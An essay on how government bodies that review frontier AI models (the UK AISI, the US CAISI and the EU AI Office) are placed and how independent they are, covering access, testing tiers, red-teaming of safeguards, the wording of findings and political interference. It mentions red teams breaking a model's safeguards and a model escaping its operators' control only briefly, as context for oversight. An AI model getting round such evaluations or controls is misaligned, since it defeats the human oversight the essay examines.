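# Government reviewers of frontier AI models: where they sit and how independent they are

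## What a government model review is, and where a finding can be changed or lost

A government model review is a public body's examination of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Specialists test what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network on its own. They also test how hard it is to get past the developer's safeguards. A finding is what they conclude about the model's capabilities, safeguards or risks. Much of the testing is pre-deployment evaluation, which takes place before the developer releases the model to customers or the public.

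In November 2023, the UK founded what it described as the first state body for reviewing frontier AI models. At the time, most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that had built them. In the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), ministers objected that nobody outside those companies could verify the results.

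A finding is evidence about a model and does not certify that the model is safe. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British body then called itself, did not aim to declare any system safe, did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate, and took no responsibility for a developer's decision to release. Other people have to act on the findings. A developer may repair a safeguard or delay a launch, and a government may warn hospitals and banks. They have good reason to do so only if they can trust that neither the developer nor a politician has distorted the result.

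Three examples show where government reviewers sit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took its present name in February 2025, belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The British Society for Immunology told its members that the government announced the move in July 2026, when it broke up the science ministry. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency of the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission.

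AISI has no basis in legislation (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026), and CAISI's responsibilities were not written into law as of mid-2026 (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). Only the AI Office can punish a developer. Its highest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026).

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Power to compel developers |
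|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK Cabinet Office | No statute | None; access by voluntary agreement |
| CAISI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | No statute defining its role (mid-2026) | None; access by voluntary agreement |
| AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of 24 January 2024; EU AI Act | Can request evaluations and impose fines |

### Five stages of a finding

Every review has the same five stages: the reviewing body gets access to the model, tests it, writes down its finding, releases the finding to someone, and someone then uses it. A developer or a politician can interfere at any stage, and the methods of interference differ enough that a safeguard at one stage does little to protect the next.

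A reviewer's findings depend on which versions of a model the developer provides. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in its first year, the AI Security Institute asked for two versions of each model: the one that customers will get, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a "helpful only" version without that training. It also wanted to switch the safeguards on and off and to train the model further itself. A tester who has only the customers' version can learn how well the refusals hold, but much less about what the model could do for someone who got past them. A developer that withholds the "helpful only" version can therefore get a finding that is accurate about the version tested but understates the risk. In the US, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding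 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which implies that they don't always do so.

Politicians, including those of another country, can also block a reviewer's access to models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, there were reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was over. The following month, the UK's AI minister told Parliament that his government had been talking to the developers and to Washington to retain AISI's access, and that its scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

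Testing combines quick methods with slower, more labour-intensive ones. Automated question sets cover a lot of material quickly, and a second AI model marks the answers against an expert's rubric. In agent tests, the model must complete a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Expert red-teamers try to get dangerous help from the model, and researchers running human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute arranged these methods in tiers and moved to the next tier when a result was worrying. The light, automated tier took one to two weeks including checks and reporting, while the heaviest took several weeks for the tests alone.

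A developer can therefore limit a review without refusing access, by allowing little time for it. If it hands over its model ten days before launch, the review is confined to the tier in which AISI itself reports low confidence that the tests reach the model's full capabilities. A developer could also record the test questions as they arrive at its servers and train later models on them, which is one reason to want the guarantees against logging that AISI seeks.

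A politician can act even earlier, by choosing which topics are studied. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute published an experiment on bias in career advice. A language model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time when told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, and 13% of the time when told the parents were less affluent. A year later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change. A government may properly set priorities for a body it funds, and nobody altered a result in this case. But the choice of topics is the hardest kind of interference to detect, because the public cannot notice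 that a finding is missing if nobody looked for it.

Reviewers turn scores into claims when they write the report. AISI's staff prepare much of the report before they start testing the model. They document and approve the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline statement to expect. They prepare early to maintain quality under time pressure, but it also means that anyone who later softens a conclusion departs from a text that colleagues have already approved.

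Developers still have room to bargain over how a finding is worded. Testers hold technical discussions with the developer before and during the work, use its internal results to calibrate their own, and report back to it before launch. If a red team needed six hours to break a model's safeguards, "testers broke the safeguards in six hours" and "only sustained effort by experts broke the safeguards" could both be true, and the developer would have every reason to argue for the second. AISI's account of its methods describes these exchanges but no instance of such bargaining. A minister may prefer the second sentence too. When the government announced AISI's new name, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, on using AI to help the economy grow. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the agreement affected a finding, but it shows that a government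 can seek a partnership with a company while its own staff test that company's product.

Release can mean a private report to the developer, a briefing for ministers or allied governments, or publication. In 2024 AISI planned to publish only some of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. Some restriction is unavoidable, because readers could use a full account of how to defeat a safeguard to do so themselves. But "proprietary" is vague enough that a developer can apply it to information that is merely embarrassing.

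Ministers and presidents can also influence whether findings are published at all. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its reports on models, Transformer reported. In the UK, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Publication benefited readers, but it depended on his willingness to ask for it.

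A sound finding can have no effect if companies or politicians don't act on it. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, says his team tells companies about the weaknesses it has found, and they try to fix them and report back. But companies have no duty to AISI to fix weaknesses before launch. Politicians can also base their decisions on other grounds. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models days before the US government restricted them, and its evaluations seem to have had little influence on what happened.

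### Capture, political direction and two kinds of independence

The examples involving developers are forms of capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees because it depends on their money, staff, information or goodwill. AISI and CAISI are not regulators, but dependence affects them in the same way. AISI has acknowledged that its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems benefited from in-depth access and from details of safeguards that the companies had not made public. Such help improves a review, but it also gives the testers something to lose. The examples involving politicians are forms of political direction, meaning instructions or pressure from ministers, a president or their offices about what to test, conclude, publish or do.

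Formal independence is legal protection against such pressure, through fixed terms for a body's leaders, limits on removing them, a separate budget, or a ban on giving the body instructions. Independence in practice is how far the body reaches and releases its findings without interference, whatever its legal protections.

A government reviewer can be protected from ministers but not from developers, or the reverse. For example, a commission might have members who serve seven-year terms and whom no minister can dismiss, and a budget no minister can cut. But if the law gives it no power to demand a model, it has to test under voluntary agreements that any developer can end at a month's notice, so it could lose access after publishing a harsh finding. An office inside a ministry might instead have a legal right to test every frontier model, with heavy fines for developers that refuse. But the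 minister could still tell it to avoid a topic or withhold its report. Either body could be described as "independent", which would mislead readers who weren't told whether that meant independent from ministers or from developers.

A reviewer can also have more freedom in practice than the law guarantees. AISI has none of the formal protections, yet it published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely. This is evidence that AISI is free to publish, at least when the government is content with the findings, but it is weak evidence about what would happen otherwise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stresses that the institute's position is fragile, because politicians, not technical staff, changed its scope, and if it lost their support, nothing would replace it.

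### How far from government should a reviewer be?

When governments call a reviewer independent, they usually mean independent of the developers, and hardly anyone defends a reviewer that depends on them. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created AISI, said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework" and that the job belonged to democratic institutions. AISI and CAISI have both used "independent" in this sense. AISI called itself "an independent evaluator" in the same document that described it as part of a government department. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, praised "independent, rigorous measurement science" in an announcement that the centre had renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect the commerce secretary's directives.

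Whether a reviewer should also be independent of the government is more contentious. One argument for independence is that governments have a stake in the findings. They want investment, growth and good relations with the countries where developers are based, and they have often promised voters that AI will bring the first two. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about AI in policing, argues that an evaluator needs independence from vendors and also from the parts of government that have staked political capital on the technology's benefits. Independence also matters for credibility, because outsiders who suspect that a minister chose the conclusion will discount a reassuring finding even when it is right.

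The first objection is about accountability. How much risk a country should run for a useful technology is not a technical question, and voters can remove a minister who answers it badly but not a commissioner with a fixed term. A House of Commons committee took this view in its report *Guardrails for Growth*, summarised in the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result.

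To judge whether a model would help an attacker, testers need to know what attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is classified. For this reason, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that only governments could run tests bearing on national security. CAISI's agreements provide for testing in classified environments, and experts from across the US government may take part.

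A commission at a distance from government also risks being ignored. Transformer credits AISI with more influence over its government than CAISI has over its own, and notes that AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. A distant commission would not have an officer in that position. It also could not easily have raised access with another government, as British ministers did in the autumn of 2026.

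These three arguments are serious but not equally strong. The need for secrets justifies giving testers security clearances and secure rooms, but a legislature could grant these to an independent body as well as to a ministry. The argument from influence is weaker than it looks, because CAISI also sits inside the executive and was still not listened to. AISI is also much larger and better funded than CAISI, so its closeness to the prime minister may not explain the difference. Accountability is the strongest argument, but it justifies letting ministers decide how the country responds to a risk, not letting them change a test's results.

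Testing and policy are harder to separate than the committee's division of labour suggests. AISI has been working on capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger some protective action, and wants to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger is tolerable, which the committee considers a job for ministers. Testers then judge whether a given model has crossed it. Ministers who set the threshold before testing begins are making policy, for which Parliament can hold them to account, but if they move it after seeing the scores, they change the finding.

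## Choosing a host: a unit inside a government department

Ministers can interfere with a review most easily when the reviewers are their own staff, as they are at AISI and CAISI. Ministers set up both bodies without legislation, inside departments that already had other responsibilities.

The British government started a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. The US government also announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's measurement standards and writes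 technical guidance that companies mostly follow by choice.

### From the tester to the minister

In Britain, AISI's staff work for the Cabinet Office, where Kanishka Narayan is minister for AI. He also holds a post in the business department and attends cabinet, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, so the chain of command between the institute and the prime minister is short.

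Ministers can instruct a unit inside their department without a formal process. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take the lead in testing models from any country. He did not need MPs' consent and told them afterwards. The unit can warn ministers just as directly. The AI Security Institute (2026) addressed its letter of 29 November to the prime minister, whose office published it the next day.

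The American chain of command is longer. CAISI's director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. The director of NIST is also an under secretary of the Commerce Department; Arvind Raman held both titles in August 2026, according to NIST. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that in November 2026 he was also filling in as head of CAISI, which had no permanent director. By then, CAISI officials also answered informally to a White House office.

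In the same article, AP called the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department". The law doesn't support that description, since no statute gives the centre's director a fixed term or forbids the commerce secretary to give it instructions. The secretary issues directives to the centre, which renegotiated its agreements with developers to match them. The White House removed one director after four days. AP may have meant only that the centre is a distinct unit, or that it doesn't belong to the developers. But a reader who took "independent" literally would overestimate how hard it is for a politician to silence the centre.

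The people in these chains can change almost everything about the two bodies without a new law, and they have changed most of it since 2025.

| What can change | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The technology secretary changed it in February 2025 | The commerce secretary changed it in June 2025; it changed again after a presidential order in September 2026 |
| Mandate | The technology secretary excluded bias and freedom of speech and added criminal misuse | The commerce secretary issued a new list of tasks in June 2025 |
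| Priorities | The technology secretary told it to test open and closed models from any country | The commerce secretary sets them by directive |
| Place in government | The prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 | It remains in NIST, but in October 2026 the White House was planning to take in three of its senior officials |
| Existence | At the government's discretion | At the government's discretion |

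Neither government has abolished its testing body. But Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day as prime minister, so a government could also quickly close an institute inside a ministry.

### What the renamings changed

In February 2025, Kyle renamed the British institute to remove the word "safety", dropped bias from the subjects it covered, and gave it new work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, whose first subjects would include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre.

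Kyle told the committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies. Such a scheme doesn't replace testing, because it doesn't have to produce findings about any particular developer's model. Kyle said in a parliamentary statement that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and a minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The institute's 2024 experiment on bias in career advice is evidence against "always", although one experiment does not show that bias was ever central to its work.

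The testers' main work continued. In his letter, Kyle still allowed that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In May 2026 the institute published a finding about hacking ability: since late 2024, the longest cyber tasks that the best models could be relied on to finish had been doubling in length every five months. In September, Narayan (2026) reported this result to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*, adding that the newest models were well above the trend. Reporting this to Parliament suggests that the government did not want only good news about AI.

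The first American renaming was a larger change because it came with a new mandate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, which dropped the word "Safety", on 3 June 2025 (MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and added that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

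The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out the centre's tasks. It was to be the industry's main contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries and check them for backdoors. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure that the US dominated international standards.

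Those last two tasks are trade policy rather than measurement, and they give a testing body a stake in how foreign regulators see American models. A tester can easily defend work on cyberattacks under that mandate, but the word "demonstrable" would make it harder to defend a search for a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a model escaping its operators' control. Kyle's letter left more room for such work.

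Supporters of the centre were still relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's later work partly supports his view. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST. It also carried out a joint exercise with AISI and agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, according to NIST's list of announcements.

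Something similar happened at NIST's consortium of outside companies and universities. In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and gave it the aim of encouraging innovation, but one of its six working groups covers the "bias and limitations of generative tools", according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Staff can evidently keep working on a subject after it is removed from the name, unless they are told to stop.

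The second American renaming began in July 2025, when Donald Trump said that he couldn't stand the name "artificial intelligence". On 29 September 2026 he signed an order telling the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* By the following afternoon NIST had retitled its long-standing web page on AI as *Super intelligence* (2017).

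This time the wording of the mandate barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the June 2025 tasks with "SI" in place of "AI". Under its new name, the centre has published advice on preparing for incidents during model training and evaluation, which is safety work in any ordinary sense.

Still, the name is odd for a testing body. Trump's order justified the term partly by the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities", and the centre's job is to measure those capabilities. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reported that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. CAISI's staff must therefore write their reports using a term chosen to improve AI's image, which won't change the test scores but may make sceptical readers trust the reports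 less.

The order's limits are also useful to anyone designing a review body. It applies to "non-statutory documents" and only as far as the law permits. If Congress had set the centre's legal name or mandate in a statute, Trump could not have changed either by order.

### When the host wants good news

Every department has its own aims, and a reviewer's findings can conflict with them. DSIT presented the 2025 renaming as part of a plan for economic growth. AISI's new host, the Cabinet Office, has even more at stake. In July 2026 its *Machinery of Government changes* announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to pursue AI's opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The Cabinet Office also took charge of spreading AI through the civil service, so the department responsible for the government's AI strategy and for increasing its use of AI now also houses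 the people who test whether the models are dangerous.

Suppose AISI found that an attacker could easily break the safeguards of a model that several ministries relied on. Officials would have to suspend the model, replace it or explain why they were keeping it. They might ask AISI to run a second round of tests, then to give the developer time to fix the fault, and then to delay its report until the fix had been checked. Each request could be sensible, and no one would have changed a score, but the public might learn of the weakness months late or not at all.

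Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung had a part in both the promotion and the testing, as the prime minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. When she stepped back from these two full-time jobs, Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for AI infrastructure. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An official working on a growth scheme with AI companies' help is in an awkward position if she must also approve a damaging report on one of them, though nothing suggests that Leung softened a finding.

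Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to such closeness when Kyle renamed AISI. Khlaaf argued that the evaluation of systems for defence "must be insulated from industry partnerships". A different unit of DSIT had negotiated the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which provided some insulation, but both units answered to the same minister.

The Commerce Department has a more obvious conflict because its mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War for that reason. In July 2025 Trump set up a programme to promote exports of American AI and asked the commerce secretary to evaluate proposals for it, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). If CAISI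 found a serious weakness in a model that the programme was promoting, the secretary would be responsible for both the finding and the effort to sell the model abroad.

NIST's own interests partly offset those of its parent department. Other laboratories and companies use its measurements because they trust them, and NIST would lose that trust if it became known for distorting results. Its scientists therefore have a professional reason, though not a legal one, to resist pressure. They also don't control the department's press office.

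A host can also want unfavourable findings. CAISI's mandate treats the US as a competitor in AI, so a finding that a Chinese model is weak or insecure is welcome. The centre evaluated one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, and the assessment that NIST displayed on the centre's page in November was of another, GLM-5.2. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its findings about American models. Its findings about Chinese models may be accurate, but readers would have more reason to believe that it applies the same standard to everyone if it published both.

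AP reported critics' fears that findings could be "altered or muted" to please the industry, but gave no example of an altered finding. The case against these hosts therefore rests on their incentives, which are reason enough to protect the testers but not to dismiss what they have published.

### What the arrangement buys

Governments accept these risks because a departmental unit can start work at once. Britain went from a taskforce to an institute in seven months, and passing legislation would probably have taken longer. Ministers can also approve special pay for scarce specialists, whom developers are also trying to hire, without amending a statute each time.

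Another benefit is that a unit inside government can call on security partners without waiting for a law to provide for them. AISI works with the defence laboratory and the cyber security centre, whose staff know what real attackers can do. CAISI has the TRAINS Taskforce, experts from across the US government who take part in evaluations and regularly comment on them.

The host's ministers can also bargain for the testers. AISI needed this help because it relies on voluntary access to models. In the autumn of 2026, Narayan's government bargained to keep AISI's access to American models, including at a gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. By October AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model.

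The drawback is that reorganising the host department also disrupts the testers' work. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned after the closure of DSIT that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random, according to Raconteur. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the closure "a big mistake". Others were more positive, and *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described expert opinion as divided. AISI may well have gained from the move, since it ended up nearer to the prime minister. But neither its staff nor Parliament had to agree to the move, and the next prime minister could move AISI again.

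### The statute that Britain promised

British ministers have proposed strengthening AISI's legal status. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim more cautiously. That November, Kyle said a law would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day.

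Binding agreements would have stopped a developer from refusing to hand over a model after a harsh report. Arm's-length status would have made it harder for a minister to choose the institute's topics or delay its reports. Either protection could have become law without the other, and a minister who wanted credit for "independence" might have preferred to legislate only for binding agreements.

Neither became law. Three months after making the promise, Kyle did not mention a bill in his press release, his letter to the committee or his statement to Parliament about the institute's new name. Narayan's update to Parliament in September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI either.

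In October 2026 Narayan went a little further, saying in a speech at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The measures he described were mostly additions to an existing cyber security bill. They included ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Later that month the government promised AISI another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), but AISI's legal position stayed as weak as before.

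Setting out AISI's existence, name and tasks in a short statute would have prevented most of the changes in the table above. The statute would protect AISI's findings only if it also specified who may instruct the testers and who decides what they publish. In the US, the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present role into law, but it would also need those provisions to protect CAISI's findings.

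### Why AISI has had more influence

AISI and CAISI are both units inside government departments, and neither has legal power, so something else must explain why Transformer found AISI more influential.

Money is the simplest explanation. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and a bigger team finds more. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some that the companies did not publish. The published findings are good evidence that AISI's testing is useful to developers, but weaker evidence about ministers.

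Funding also doesn't explain the most telling American case, the restrictions on Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have had enough staff to test one of the models in time, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The decision then resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, none of whom had to heed CAISI.

Distance from power may have mattered more, because officials are more likely to act on a warning from someone they already know and trust. CAISI is a unit of an agency of a department, and the people who settled the Anthropic case were mostly in or around the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that a White House official argued for moving the centre's leaders on these grounds, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. AISI had Leung, who advised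 the prime minister, and an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

But people get that kind of access only if leaders want to give it to them. Successive British prime ministers built up AISI and were proud of it. The White House removed one of CAISI's directors partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. If this explanation is right, CAISI's problem is political, and a larger budget or a better place in government would not solve it.

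The two governments have also faced different decisions. The US government can restrict the world's leading developers, but any restriction costs an American company money and leads its allies to lobby the president. Britain has not faced a comparable choice about a frontier model, and most of the companies that AISI tests are foreign. AISI's advice has mainly led to warnings, repairs and better defences, which few people in government have reason to oppose. Its influence could be much weaker if it advised ministers to do something expensive, such as withdrawing a model from the civil service.

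I find the political explanation for CAISI the most convincing. I think the best reason not to copy the British arrangement on trust is that AISI's influence is untested.

Two changes in the autumn of 2026 may help to separate these explanations. If the CAISI officials who move to the White House gain a real say over how the government treats new models, distance was a large part of the problem, but if their findings still make no difference, it wasn't. In Britain, Leung stopped being the prime minister's full-time adviser, and AISI's letter still reached him two months later, in November. This is an early sign that AISI's access to him does not depend on her holding that job, although she remains AISI's vice-chair.

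## Choosing a host: an executive that also enforces the law

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the AI Office has the force of law behind its requests, so a developer can't easily deny it access. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The politicians above these reviewers therefore have more reasons to care what they find.

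### Who signs a decision

The Commission set up the Office before the AI Act became law. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) makes the Office part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy. The Office follows that department's annual plan and takes its officials from the department's staff. The decision does not give the Office a separate budget, a head with a fixed term or protection against instructions.

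The Office's staff answer to the head of DG CONNECT, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy. She is one of 27 commissioners, led by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Office investigates developers, evaluates their models and helps prepare decisions, but the Commission adopts them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that the Commission itself imposes the fines. Saying that the AI Office can fine a developer is therefore shorthand.

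The difference matters when a finding is unwelcome. If Virkkunen or von der Leyen held back a draft decision during a trade negotiation, the finding behind it would not change, but it would have no legal effect.

The Office also has its own reasons to want good news about AI. Its tasks under the 2024 decision include supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contributing to the EU's competitiveness. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Those for AI safety and for regulation and compliance do most of the enforcement, while the others cover robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for the good of society. The subjects covered by the Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, include "innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation", according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act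 rules and new transparency requirements*. In Britain and the US, promoting AI is mainly the job of the department that houses the testers, whereas in Brussels it is also the job of the testing body itself.

### Independent of governments, but not of the Commission

Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union protects the Commission's independence by forbidding commissioners to take instructions from any government. The French government, for example, may not order a commissioner to treat Mistral AI, a French developer, leniently. This rule shields the AI Office from the 27 national governments, but not from the commissioners, who are its superiors.

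EU law demands much more independence for data protection authorities, which check how companies and public bodies use personal data. They must act with "complete independence", and the European Court of Justice explained what that means in *Commission v Germany* (2010). In Germany, state governments scrutinised the authorities that supervised private companies. The European Commission took Germany to court over this in 2007. Germany replied that the authorities needed independence only from the companies they supervised, and that the state governments were only checking that the authorities obeyed the law.

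The court sided with the Commission, holding that an independent body must be able to act "without taking any instructions or being put under any pressure", including from the state. A government might favour companies that were important to the local economy, or might itself want to use the data. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough, and the judges did not ask for proof that any German government had interfered. They reasoned that officials might adjust their decisions in advance to suit the people scrutinising them, which the court called "prior compliance", and that the authorities had to be above any suspicion of partiality.

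Germany also argued that officials with power over citizens and companies should answer to a minister. The court replied that a parliament or government can appoint the authority's leaders, a legislature can define its powers and require regular reports, and courts can review its decisions. None of this requires letting a minister change individual decisions. This argument works better for findings about models than for decisions about acceptable risk, which are more political than judging whether a company has broken data protection law.

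The AI Office would fail the court's test. That doesn't make it unlawful, because the judges were interpreting a directive on data protection and the AI Act doesn't require the Office to be independent of the Commission. But the Commission won its case by arguing against the kind of arrangement it later chose for AI. The AI Act also has a more independent enforcer than the AI Office, which enforces the rules for models such as OpenAI's. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who may take instructions from nobody, enforces the Act for AI systems that the EU's own institutions use, such as a chatbot in the Commission's offices.

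Legal independence can stop ministers from blocking a case, but it doesn't guarantee vigorous enforcement. Data protection authorities across the EU must all meet the same standard of "complete independence". *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines in 2024, while those in a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Citing campaign groups, it adds that Ireland's authority, which supervises most of the large American platforms, has never completed an inquiry into Google.

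### What outsiders can force

Because the Office has so little protection inside the Commission, outside checks matter more. The AI Act provides for a panel of scientists and a board of member states, and the EU courts can review what the Commission does.

| Check | What it can force | What it cannot force |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The AI Office must assess a formal alert and either act on it or close it | An investigation, a demand for information, a test or a restriction |
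| AI Board | The AI Office must inform it before acting on an alert | Any change to a decision, or any action at all |
| EU courts | They can annul a Commission decision, and cancel, reduce or increase a fine | They cannot open a case themselves |

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026. Most work in universities, and the members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission. Members may not work for a developer or take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

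Their strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. The panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model is capable enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. More than half of the panel, at least 31 of its 60 members, must vote for an alert, but the panel can prepare one without the Commission's permission. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or request changes to it. If it decides against all three, it closes the alert.

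An alert therefore makes the Office consider a danger that it might have preferred to ignore, but the Office controls what follows. It can ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks don't start until that information arrives. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert. It must tell the AI Board before it acts on an alert, but not when it decides not to act. The regulation also doesn't name alerts among the documents that the panel's secretariat must publish, so the Office could close an alert without the public or the member states hearing of it.

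The panel would also find it hard to gather evidence against the Office's wishes. A third of the members must back a request for a developer's documents, and the Office can still refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. If the Office agrees, only the member leading the task and two contributors may read the documents. A majority of the panel would then have to vote on an alert based largely on what three colleagues told them.

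These rules protect the panel from developers better than they protect it from the Commission. The Commission selects members for renewable two-year terms, which gives those who want another term a reason to avoid displeasing it. It also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. In November 2026 the list of members still included Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser. The list may have been out of date, but the regulation explicitly bans employment and contracts only with developers.

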